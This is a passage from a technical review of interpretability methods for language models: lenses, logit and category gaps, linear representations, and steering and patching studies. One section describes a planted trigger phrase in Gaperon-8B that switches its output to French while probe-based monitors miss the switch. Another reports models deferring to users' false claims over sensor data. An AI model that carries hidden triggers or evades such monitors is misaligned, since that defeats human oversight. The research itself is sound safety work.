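Lombardo and colleagues used tuned lenses to study where in the residual stream predictive information lies and how that location changes with depth. They trained one lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 226 million tokens of text. They wrote each lens's matrix as the identity plus a correction and took the directions the correction responds to most strongly. The number of these directions was usually 5 to 15% of the number of coordinates in the residual stream. They then measured how closely these directions match between neighbouring layers.

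Agreement rose over the early layers, stayed high for most of the network and fell towards the end. Lombardo and colleagues divided this curve into three phases:

| Phase | Share of depth | Logit lens gives the final token first | Phase length per extra layer, Qwen2.5 | Phase length per extra layer, OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 19.8% | about 1% | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59.0% | 3–10% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
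| Focal Convergence | 21.2% | 30–50% | 0.00 | 0.11 |

In the first phase, the layers add new directions to the stream. Lombardo and colleagues interpret this as seeding several candidate tokens in superposition, storing them along overlapping directions. The tuned lens ranked the model's eventual prediction first at roughly 20% of positions early in this phase and about 35% by its end. That token was in the top five nearly twice as often as it was first, so it typically had close competing tokens.

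In the second phase, the model narrows down the candidate tokens. The tuned lens's top guess became correct at about 56% of positions, while the logit lens still failed at 90% of positions or more. In the third phase, the layers write vectors up to ten times as long, along fewer directions, and the feed-forward parts contribute most of this. The logit lens begins to catch up only in this phase, which fits the idea that these layers move an existing preference into directions that the unembedding uses.

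The last two columns of the table show which phases lengthen when a model has more layers. Ten extra layers in a Qwen2.5 model lengthen the middle phase by about nine layers and leave the last phase unchanged. In OLMo2 models, ten extra layers lengthen the middle phase by about six. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that deeper models use most of their additional layers to choose between candidates.

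The difference between the two lenses is solid evidence that the logit lens misses predictive information in these models. The evidence for three distinct phases is weaker, because the procedure would divide any curve into three parts. It always places two boundaries, one in each half of the network, where the curve bends most. However, simple one-peaked curves fit the rise, plateau and fall well, and the boundaries moved little when the researchers used more or fewer directions.

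The directions also come from the lens's correction, so the model may not use them in the same way. Near the output the lens has little to correct, so its strongest directions may be partly noise, which alone could lower the agreement between layers. The phase names suggest a mechanism, but Lombardo and colleagues did not intervene on the models and describe their evidence as correlational.

The early success of the tuned lens also has a simpler explanation than stored candidates. After one layer, the stream is still mostly information about the current token, which is often enough to guess the next one, as Elhage and colleagues showed for a transformer with no layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that early guesses are heavily skewed toward common tokens. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top token was one of the ten most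 frequent tokens in English Wikipedia more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the model's final predictions.

In the four models studied, roughly 60–80% of early top guesses were replaced by a different token at the output. This agrees with Lombardo and colleagues' finding that 20–35% of top guesses were correct in the first phase. An early lead for "the" over "cup" may therefore reflect only that "the" is common.

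### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a lens based on cause and effect. A nudge to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and changes the final residual stream at that position and later ones. For a small nudge, this change equals a fixed matrix, called the Jacobian, times the nudge. Each entry of the Jacobian gives the effect of one early coordinate on one final coordinate.

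The Jacobian differs between prompts, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

J_ℓ = average of ∂r_L(t′) / ∂r_ℓ(t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. The lens multiplies r_ℓ by J_ℓ and applies the model's usual readout. A high score for a token means that, on average across contexts, a vector like r_ℓ makes the model more likely to output that token at the current position or a later one. In the three-coordinate example, suppose the later layer makes its conversion in only half the contexts. The averaged Jacobian then adds (0.5, −0.5) for each unit of the third coordinate, so the lens favours "cup" even on prompts where the later layer makes no conversion.

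The three lenses differ mainly in the matrix they put before the readout. The logit lens uses the identity, the tuned lens a matrix fitted to match the output, and the Jacobian lens an average of measured effects. If M_ℓ is that matrix, the contrast direction for "cup" and "glass" at layer ℓ becomes

M_ℓᵀ (w_cup − w_glass)

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of the matrix. Different matrices give different contrast directions, so the same vector can favour "cup" under one lens and "glass" under another.

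The choice between the tuned and Jacobian lenses matters most when a model works through an intermediate step. In one example, the model had to identify the planet Mars first to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but it gave word fragments before about 58% of the way through.

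Neel Nanda explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. A fitted map predicts everything that usually follows from the current state, including results that later layers have yet to compute, whereas a Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that computation.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt where they knew which hidden intermediate the model should compute. The Jacobian lens recovered it most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two and large on four. On the prompts with several factual steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. Swapping one intermediate for another along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the answer to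 match the new intermediate more often than using the other lenses' directions.

### The imminent token appears late

For most of the network, the Jacobian lens's top token differs from the token the model is about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" over a range of layers. In the final layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word.

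The same switch appeared in ordinary text. The lens almost never matched the model's next token in the early layers. On a depth scale from 0 to 100, its accuracy began to rise at about 38, climbed slowly, and jumped in the last few layers, after about 92. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range a workspace and the last layers motor layers, because the vectors there drive what the model is about to output.

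The researchers acknowledge that they chose the late boundary by judgement after looking at the measurements. They cannot rule out that the lens fails in the first third of the network, and next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers. The late jump still fits the last phase that Lombardo and colleagues describe, although the models and lenses differ.

In a middle layer, the gap between the Jacobian-lens scores for "cup" and "glass" shows how much more strongly the vector disposes the model to mention one word than the other at some point. If the model is about to write "the" and then "cup", the lens may correctly rank "cup" above "the". The scores reliably indicate the next token only in the last layers.

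### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium found that the logit lens did better at almost every layer. The main metric was how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers. The experimenter counted the remaining layer as a win for the Jacobian lens, but the two were nearly tied there, with ranks of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens.

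A second metric extended to the five tokens after the current position. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens was worse by about 8 to 9 nats at every distance, even though it averages over later positions and so should do well on this metric. In GPT-2 Medium, the deficit grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the furthest.

The first fit used only 30 sequences, against the original 1,000. Refitting on 150 changed little, and Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough to beat the other lenses on their own tests, so sample size is probably not the main problem. The choice of positions used in the fit mattered much more. Excluding the first 16 positions of each sequence reduced the mean of the early layers' median ranks from 8,320 to 1,937, and excluding the first 32 reduced it to 408. The logit lens still did much better, but the mean was still falling at the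 last setting tried, so the best possible fit is unknown.

Token frequency distorts the rank metric. Both lenses add a constant b_t to each token's score, and in GPT-2 this constant correlates with the logarithm of the token's frequency (r = 0.656). Common tokens therefore get good ranks even from a vector that contains no useful information, and the correct token is often a common one. Without the constant, the correct token's rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the Jacobian lens. The same lens did better at each layer with or without the constant. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a rank of about 25,000, so the Jacobian lens did worse than chance at the first layer, which suggests a poor fit.

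Token frequency also made the Jacobian lens look better than it was in one case. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ made the lens win at 7 of 11 layers, but its top token across all 60 prompts was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

The main metric does not test what Gurnee and colleagues claimed. They report the same ordering in their own models, where the Jacobian lens agreed with the next-token distribution less well than even the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this desirable because they designed the lens to expose intermediate concepts. Their measurements already contradict the idea that the lens should predict the output better, which readers could expect from its description as a correction for changing coordinates.

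The test on later tokens matches the lens's definition more closely, and its poor result is evidence against using the lens as a general forecast of upcoming text. But the test doesn't measure whether the lens recovers a hidden intermediate result, or whether replacing that result changes the answer. GPT-2 is also poorly suited to showing an improvement, because the logit lens works unusually well on it and such small models may do little multi-step reasoning within one pass.

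Evidence from larger models is mixed. Nanda and two collaborators fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts. They replicated the results on multilingual prompts and typing errors, but not on poetry and arithmetic. On questions with several factual steps, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate one, so that test did not isolate the intermediate answer. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and suggests that experimenter error or a weaker model may explain the failures. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Minerva-7B. The Jacobian lens detected four suppressed answers that the logit lens missed, and the logit lens detected none that the Jacobian lens missed, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.125).

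The GPT-2 result therefore leaves the original claim about intermediates largely untested, but it does show that the Jacobian lens is a poor choice for tracking the competing next tokens in those two models.

### What a crossing shows

Suppose the score for "cup" overtakes the score for "glass" at layer 20. Under the logit lens, this means the direct contributions up to that layer now favour "cup", apart from any effect of biases. Under the tuned lens, it means "cup" has become the better prediction of the two. Under the Jacobian lens, it means the vector now disposes the model more towards saying "cup" than "glass" at some point. None of these results implies that the next token was fixed as "cup" at layer 20.

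Later layers can still reverse the order, as the frequent changes in early guesses show. Even a lasting change of order may result more from how the lens decodes each layer than from how the model chooses between the tokens. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions and ranked the four answer letters at every layer. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on one set of questions jumped from 26%, about chance, to 87% at layer 25 and then hardly changed. They interpret layer 25 as the point where the model commits to an answer.

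But they define this layer as the one where the eventual answer's average rank improves most, and any network will have such a layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the same questions was 63% at that layer and rose to 80% by the end, so many answers were still changing. The logit lens would also show a sudden jump if earlier layers had already determined the answer and this layer only converted it into the final layer's coordinates.

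Other measurements of the same choice often give different layers:

- In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), the logit-lens margin between two answer tokens emerged at a median layer of 4.5 across 30 items, while two other internal measures of commitment emerged at layers 11 and 15.
- In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of emotion words in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the target word first entered the logit lens's top 50 at a median layer of 23. Separate classifiers had stopped improving by layer 20, and adding a vector to change the output worked best near layer 19.

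In one study the lens gave the earliest estimate of when the token was chosen, and in the other it gave the latest, so subtracting a fixed delay would not correct its estimates.

Information can also be readable without affecting the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, classifiers could read the count from the vectors at the object positions, but replacing those vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at these positions changed the answer, even though classifiers could recover little about the count from them.

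Interventions are therefore better evidence of when the model chooses a token, if they separate effects on that choice from direct effects on the logits. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes removing the answer token's direction from the residual stream at four depths, which changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. This confirms that the direction affects the answer. But removing it also lowers the answer's logit directly through the running sum, so the result does not show when the model made the choice.

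Gupta, Yeung and colleagues instead replaced the vector at the answer position while Pythia-6.9B answered a multiple-choice question. The new vector came from a sentiment task, where the valid answers were "positive" and "negative". When they replaced the vector in the early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. When they replaced it in the later layers, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top, so the two methods agree here. The experiment shows when the model settled on which options were valid, but not when it picked one of them.

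Copying a vector between two runs of the same task could address that. Given one prompt that the model completes with "cup" and a similar one that it completes with "glass", an experimenter can copy the last position's vector from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, and find the earliest layer from which the copy always changes the output to "glass". From that layer on, the copied vector is enough to determine the choice between the two words for this pair of prompts. The information behind the choice may still have existed earlier at other positions, as it did for "plasma" in GPT-2.

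## From single tokens to categories of output

A contest between "cup" and "glass" has one token on each side. Many questions about a model's output are broader, such as whether the next word will be French or English. Several tokens then count for each side, and their probabilities add up. For two sets of tokens A and B, at T = 1, the category gap is

G = log Σ_{a in A} exp(z_a) − log Σ_{b in B} exp(z_b)

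The softmax denominator cancels, so G is the log of A's total probability minus the log of B's. With one token in each set, G is the difference between the two tokens' logits.

Suppose that after "She poured the milk into the" a model gives "cup" a logit of 2.0, "glass" 1.9 and "bowl" 2.4. Let A be the things people drink from, "cup" and "glass", and let B be "bowl". Greedy decoding picks "bowl". But the exponentials are 7.39, 6.69 and 11.02, so A accounts for 14.08 of the total 25.10, or about 56% of the three tokens' combined probability, and G is 0.24. Sampling would therefore produce a token from A more often than "bowl".

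Temperature can change which category is most probable, although it never changes the order of tokens. At T = 0.5 the share of A falls to 45%, and the two categories are level at about T = 0.65. The log of the summed exponentials of n logits lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log n. A category of n tokens can therefore be more probable than a category with a higher top logit only if the gap between their top logits is less than log n, which is 0.69 for two tokens and 4.6 for a hundred.

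G depends only on the tokens in the two sets. Probabilities of 0.2% and 0.1% give the same gap as 60% and 30%, so a large gap does not mean either category is likely.

### Why the boundary between categories curves

Two tokens tie on a flat surface, but two categories generally do not. The origin of the token vectors is arbitrary, so place "bowl" at (0, 0), "cup" at (1, 0) and "glass" at (0, 1), with no biases. At u = (x, y), "cup" leads "bowl" by x and "glass" leads it by y. The example above corresponds to u = (−0.4, −0.5). The categories tie where

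exp(x) + exp(y) = 1

This curve is the category boundary, and it passes through (−0.69, −0.69) and (−0.1, −2.35). Greedy decoding picks "bowl" whenever x and y are both negative, so the edges of its "bowl" region are straight and meet at a corner at (0, 0). The category boundary lies inside that region and is rounded where the region has a corner. Between the two boundaries, "bowl" is the most likely token, but A is the more likely category.

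The direction in which G rises fastest depends on where u is:

direction = Σ_{a in A} p(a | A) w_a − Σ_{b in B} p(b | B) w_b

Here p(a | A) is token a's share of A's probability. At u = (−0.4, −0.5) the direction is about (0.52, 0.48), because "cup" and "glass" are almost equally likely. At (−0.1, −2.35) it is (0.90, 0.10), because "glass" is much less likely than "cup".

A plain average of the token vectors gives (0.5, 0.5) everywhere and ignores the size of each set. In the example, the average logit in A is 1.95, so an average would put A behind "bowl" by 0.45. Adding log 2 for the two tokens in A puts A ahead by 0.24, which is almost exact because their logits are close. If the logits in A were 5.0 and −1.1, their average would still be 1.95, but the log of their summed exponentials would be 5.0. Large categories have this problem after most prompts, since only a few words in a set of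 several hundred French words could come next.

### Finding one direction for a concept

Researchers still usually look for a single direction for each concept. They can average the differences between unembedding vectors over matched pairs such as "king" and "queen". They can run the model on French and English sentences and subtract one group's average internal vector from the other's. Or they can train a probe, usually a logistic regression, and use its weights β as the direction. The probe estimates the probability of a concept as σ(β · u + c), where σ turns any number into a probability.

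These methods can give different results. Differences of unembedding vectors don't depend on any prompts, but they describe only the readout. Probes and differences of averages work at any layer, but they depend on which texts the researchers choose. If the French sentences are more formal than the English ones, the difference of averages will include formality, and a probe can learn such correlations too.

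A vector that is added to a state also differs mathematically from a vector that measures one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the two respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose the average difference and the probe weights are both (1, 1), and we double the first coordinate of every state. The average difference becomes (2, 1), but the probe weights have to become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores as before. The two vectors now point in different directions, although the concept hasn't changed. Treating them as the same object requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and the choice of rule is an extra assumption.

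Yao and colleagues find such shifts within single studies. Researchers in one well-known study of why models refuse requests computed one vector from average activations. They added it at full length in some experiments and removed only its direction in others, so its length mattered only when they added it. Both interventions worked, but they support slightly different claims about a "refusal direction".

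### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. It goes back to word vectors from 2013, in which the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 612 papers using the term by December 2025 and argue that many of them do not treat the hypothesis as falsifiable.

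The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models arrange the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. The circle lies in a plane, so, as Yao and colleagues note, it contradicts the claim that every feature is one-dimensional but is consistent with linear features of higher dimension. Many experiments support the weak form, that some features are directions, but Lee and colleagues point out that hardly any result could count against it.

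The answer can also depend on how researchers define the feature. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, probes for black and white stones were only 62–75% accurate. Probes that distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) make the hypothesis precise for the readout. They distinguish three meanings: word pairs that differ in a concept have parallel difference vectors, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They also connect the three.

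If w_queen − w_king is a positive multiple of some vector v, then the gap between the two logits is the same multiple of v · u. If the differences for "woman" and "man" and for every other pair are also positive multiples of v, then v measures the concept in all of them. This assumption that the differences are parallel extends the contrast direction from a single pair to a category.

The assumption also determines when a category boundary is flat. Suppose every token in A has a partner in B, the differences within the pairs are all positive multiples of v, and the model has no biases. Then the two tokens in each pair have equal logits where v · u = 0, so the two categories are equally probable there. If every difference equals v, the category gap is exactly v · u everywhere. The boundary between drinking vessels and bowls curves because their tokens have no such pairing.

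The researchers tested the assumption on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using single-token word pairs for each concept. The concepts included verb forms, plurals, gender and four language pairs. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well the left-out pair aligned with it. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs aligned much better than random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

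### The causal inner product

Adding the contrast direction to u can make a model write "queen" instead of "king", but it may also change the output in other ways. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (2, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for the French word "roi" and (3, 1) for "reine". Adding (1, 0) to u raises "queen" by 2 over "king", but it also raises "roi" by 1 over "king", so the output becomes more French. Adding (1, −1) instead still raises "queen" by 2 over "king" and leaves the gap between "roi" and "king" unchanged.

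Gender and language are causally separable in the terminology of Park, Choe and Veitch, because a word can vary in one and keep the other fixed. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, since a word cannot move freely along both. A causal inner product is a rule for angles under which all separable concepts are orthogonal. The researchers estimate one as

⟨v, v′⟩ = vᵀ C⁻¹ v′

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. The vector to add for a concept with output direction v is then C⁻¹ v. For the four royal words, this formula gives a multiple of (1, −1), the vector that changes gender alone. Multiplying by C⁻¹ enlarges the components of v along directions that the unembedding reads weakly, so the steering vector has to move further along them.

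The formula assumes that the position of a random vocabulary word on one separable concept is uncorrelated with its position on another. For example, knowing that a word is French should reveal little about its gender. This assumption still allows many causal inner products, one for each way of assigning a positive number to every dimension. The researchers set all these numbers to 1 and say they have no principled reason to prefer this choice.

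The estimated directions worked when tested on real states. The direction from French to Spanish separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. Adding the gender vector to the final state for "Long live the" changed the most likely word from "king" to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and to "queen" from 0.2 upwards. The gap between "King" and "king" stayed nearly constant, but the order of "Queen" and "queen" reversed, so capitalisation was not perfectly separate from gender.

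Near-orthogonality of concepts is weaker evidence than it appears. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" and appear even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Rescaling by C⁻¹ also equalises the spread of the vocabulary across directions, and Lee and colleagues cite work showing that this alone can make random vectors nearly orthogonal. The agreement between pairs of the same concept is harder to dismiss, because random word pairs did not show it. It is also harder to dismiss the finding that related concepts, such as verb forms, were not orthogonal to one another.

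The method also needs suitable word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept that has no such pairs. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extended the approach to concepts without natural opposites, such as being an animal. They represent a feature as a vector and a set of categories as a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. They estimated these representations for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. However, *Intricacies* makes the same objection to the polytopes. Other researchers use the inner product in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) to study contrasts between languages.

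All the proofs concern the state just before the unembedding. They do not show that a concept has a direction in an earlier layer, let alone the same direction. Even for that final state, the argument that training does not determine the inner product relies on u being able to take any value, but a real transformer's normalisation restricts which changes of coordinates the network can compensate for.

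### From logit gaps to probabilities

All three researchers behind the causal inner product returned to the problem with a new co-author in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026). They object that "logit differences are not probabilities". Suppose that after "He is my" the logits are 3 for "father", 0 for "mother" and 1 for "friend", which gives "friend" a probability of 11%. A steering vector then lowers "father" to 1.5, raises "mother" to 1.5 and leaves the unrelated word "friend" at 1. The two family words are now equally likely, but their combined probability has fallen and that of "friend" has risen to 23%.

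Their measure of a concept avoids this confusion by dividing the total probability of the target words by the total probability of the target and original words together. This ratio equals A's share in the category gap. They track the combined probability of the two sets separately. An ideal intervention would change the ratio without changing the combined probability.

The method they propose, dual steering, starts from a trained probe with weights β. It looks for the state that reaches a chosen probe score while changing the output distribution as little as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distribution to the new one. Let φ(u) be the average token vector, with each token weighted by its current probability. The gradient of the divergence is φ(new u) − φ(old u), and at the best state this has to point along β:

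φ(new u) = φ(old u) + tβ

Ordinary steering adds β to u, whereas dual steering adds it to the average token vector. In practice, dual steering takes small steps Δu that solve C_p Δu = εβ, where C_p is the covariance of the token vectors weighted by their current probabilities. C_p therefore changes with every step, and a pair of words with almost no probability has almost no influence on it, whereas the 2023 method weighted all tokens equally and so used a fixed covariance. The move from logit distance to the Fisher term in Xu's experiments changes the weighting in the same way.

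The team tested the method on Gemma-3-4B and on an image–text model. In one example, the context ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim was to change the next token from a plain verb such as "maintain" to the third-person form "maintains". While shifting the verb form, ordinary steering also moved a good deal of probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". Dual steering moved probability mostly from one verb form to the other. Across concepts, dual steering changed the unrelated part of the distribution less than ordinary steering did.

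The advantage shrinks when ordinary steering uses a difference of average states instead of a difference of average token vectors. Steering along that direction often left the combined probability of the word pairs nearly constant anyway, though it could still change the ranking of other outputs.

Dual steering cannot take every step, because the average token vector always lies within the convex hull of the token vectors. When "father" and "uncle" hold nearly all the probability, C_p has almost no variation along the direction from "father" to "mother", and the equation may have no solution. The remedy is to add a small constant to the matrix, which first spreads some of the probability to other words.

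Their guarantee also requires the probe to capture the concept perfectly at every state with the same score. Park, Nief and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on limited data rarely do. Their experiments change only the final state, whereas most steering takes place in earlier layers.

### Signals before a switch

Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, studied when models switch from one category to another, which we cannot tell from a category's output direction alone. They used a memory test that psychologists give to people, asking five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many different animals as they could. They sampled 100 lists from each model at temperature 0.9. The models tended to list related animals in runs, such as several sea animals, before moving to another group. An animal counted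 as a switch if it shared no category with the one before it.

Animals that began a new run had lower next-token probabilities than those that continued one. For four of the models, the researchers used the Jacobian lens to find the 25 highest-scoring concepts in earlier layers. The models were more likely to switch groups when fewer of these 25 were unnamed animals from the current group. In all but the Qwen model, this count was more closely related to switching than the number of animals left in the whole group.

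Lens scores for words that describe a group, such as "water", rose before a switch into that group. Scores for the wrong groups also rose, but less, and fell sharply at the switch. Leckie and colleagues suggest that the groups compete and that the losing groups are eliminated, although the lens scores alone cannot show competition.

In a separate analysis, the researchers looked for a direction that signals switching in general, whatever the next group is. They trained a classifier on the residual stream one position before each animal and tested it on groups left out of training. In Gemma-2-9B, it ranked a randomly chosen switch above a randomly chosen non-switch at best 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. At the position of the switch itself, this rose to 87%.

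As a run continued, the states also moved further along the direction that predicted a switch. A similar build-up occurs in the brains of people doing the task. But a count of animals since the last switch would also rise during a run and help predict its end, so the build-up does not show that the direction represents a decision to switch.

### Steering as a causal test

Steering can test whether such a direction affects the output. During generation the experimenter adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at layer ℓ:

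r_ℓ → r_ℓ + s R d

Here d is a direction of length 1, R is the average length of the residual stream at that layer, and s sets the strength and sign of the push. Leckie and colleagues used strengths of 0.5 and −0.5 for most models. At layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B, the switch rate rose from 0.29 to 0.70 with the positive push and fell to 0.07 with the negative one. Random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the switching direction, had significantly smaller effects at each model's most effective layers. The negative push had less effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

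These are large changes. Adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the residual stream turns it by about 27 degrees, perhaps into states that ordinary lists never produce. One printed example of a list with few switches repeats "Cow", "Pig" and "Goat" several times. The model may therefore switch less often partly because it gets stuck repeating the same animals, and not only because it searches farm animals more thoroughly.

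Leckie and colleagues also steered models towards particular groups. When they added the average lens direction of a group's animals, Gemma-2-9B named one of those animals next in up to 68% of attempts. This worked best at layer 40 of 42, which is so close to the output that the vector raises the animals' logits almost directly. Adding the direction for a group word such as "water" worked in up to 45% of attempts, at layer 32. The second result is more informative about the model's computation, because the later layers have to turn the group into a specific animal.

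The distinction matters even more in a study of conflicting evidence. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, gave four models sensor data and a contradictory statement from a user. For example, motion readings might indicate walking while the user claimed to be sitting. The models had to answer with one of four letters, under greedy decoding, and the sensor was right in all 252 conflicts. When the sensor data were raw numbers, the models followed the sensors in at most 1.6% of cases and the user in at least 90%.

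The researchers compared the final state with and without each source of evidence. Apart from rescaling by normalisation, only the part of the change that lies in the span of the four letters' unembedding vectors can affect the choice among the letters. They divided the length of this part by the length of the whole change, leaving out the component that only lengthens the state. The ratio was 0.03 to 0.08 for numerical sensor data and 0.07 to 0.17 for user statements. A random change in 4,096 dimensions would give about 0.03. Most of the change was therefore outside this span, even for the statement that determined the answer.

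They then pushed the state along the contrast direction from the user's letter to the correct one. This corrected 80.2% of 802 wrong answers, while random pushes corrected none. The result strongly confirms that the direction controls the output, but the readout formula already implies that a large enough push would have this effect, whatever caused the mistake.

Removing the user's contribution from the letter directions is a better test of the cause. On the numerical tasks, this removal raised accuracy from at most 1.6% to between 4.7% and 30.0%, while removing random components of equal length had no effect. The user's statement was therefore suppressing the right answer. But guessing among four letters would be right 25% of the time, so the models still made little use of the sensors without the statement's influence.

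Zhang and colleagues also report that their formula for the margin closely matches the observed margin, with correlations of 0.79 to 1.00. This is weaker evidence that the formula can forecast the margin, because they compute its interaction term from the state with both sources present, which already contains the outcome.

A forum post describes a related case in GPT-2 Small. Its author, who has no background in machine learning, did the work in about a week with AI assistants. After "The temperature was 98.", GPT-2 has to treat the full stop as a decimal point or as the end of a sentence. The author measured the total probability of a category, single-digit tokens, which was 88% at first. The author then computed the average difference between four sentence endings and four decimals and added it at layer 3. The total was still 88% at a strength of 20, but fell to 0.1% at 30. None of 100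 random directions had a comparable effect.

The author interprets the sudden drop as a fold, a type of abrupt transition studied in catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics. But the softmax alone can turn a steady change in logits into a sharp change in probability. The post says that the gap between the leading digit and the leading sentence-ending token also changed much faster over that range, which would point to a nonlinearity in the layers. This still doesn't show that the nonlinearity is a fold, since many nonlinear functions have a steep section. Replacing only the state's component along the direction at layer 5 cut the digits to 0.2% while barely changing the state's length. This is better evidence that the component matters, because it rules out the state's size as the explanation.

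Random controls are a less demanding test than they seem. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has less than 4% of its length along any chosen direction, so adding a random vector of length 30 moves the state only about 1 unit along that direction. These controls rule out general disruption as the cause, but they don't show whether another meaningful direction, such as one for sentence length or topic, would work just as well.

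### A cause that the probes miss

A direction can predict an output without contributing to it, as object counts did in the final layer of the vision models discussed earlier. A direction can also contribute to an output without predicting it. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers had planted a harmless phrase in its training data. When the phrase followed an English text, the model continued in French in 98.9% of tests.

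The researchers trained a probe at each layer on 30 pairs of sentences to tell French from English. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. When the phrase followed English text, they classified the state as English through most of the middle and late layers and switched to French only at the end. A monitor that relied on these probes would have predicted English output until almost the last layer.

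Patching showed that the signal was present at the last position in the early, middle and last layers tested. The researchers replaced the state at that position with one from a run in which common English words took the place of the phrase. This removed about 95% of the shift towards French at each layer they tested. An earlier version of the test, which used random noise instead of English words, had the same effect at every layer. Early attention heads assembled the signal at the last position by about layer 7. The feed-forward part of the last layer then turned it into higher French logits and accounted for roughly 62% of the effect.

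Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French, but the probes support only the weaker claim that it lies outside the directions those probes use. In layers 16 to 29, the differences between paired French and English sentences were too inconsistent to define a stable natural direction. The patching result does not depend on that direction. However, patching replaces the whole state at the last position, which also contains ordinary information about the text, so it cannot isolate the signal's own direction.

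The study's main score is the average logit of selected French tokens minus that of selected English ones, so it has all the weaknesses of averaging. Its median was 5.5 after the phrase and −0.7 without it. The researchers also compared the total probabilities of French and English tokens, which corresponds to the sign of the category gap. The French total was higher in 98% of prompts with the phrase and in 12% of prompts with the phrase's tokens in random order. The two measures agree here because the effect is large.

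Steering along a direction shows that the later layers respond to it. Patching removes or replaces part of the model's normal activations, which tests whether the model depends on that part in that run. The evidence comes mostly from steering in the animal lists and mostly from patching in Gaperon, where no one has yet found a single direction that turns on the language switch.

### Why the first token may not settle the answer

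All these measurements concern the next token, but people usually care about the whole answer. The probability that a complete answer belongs to category A is

P(answer in A) = Σ_t P(t) × P(answer in A | t)

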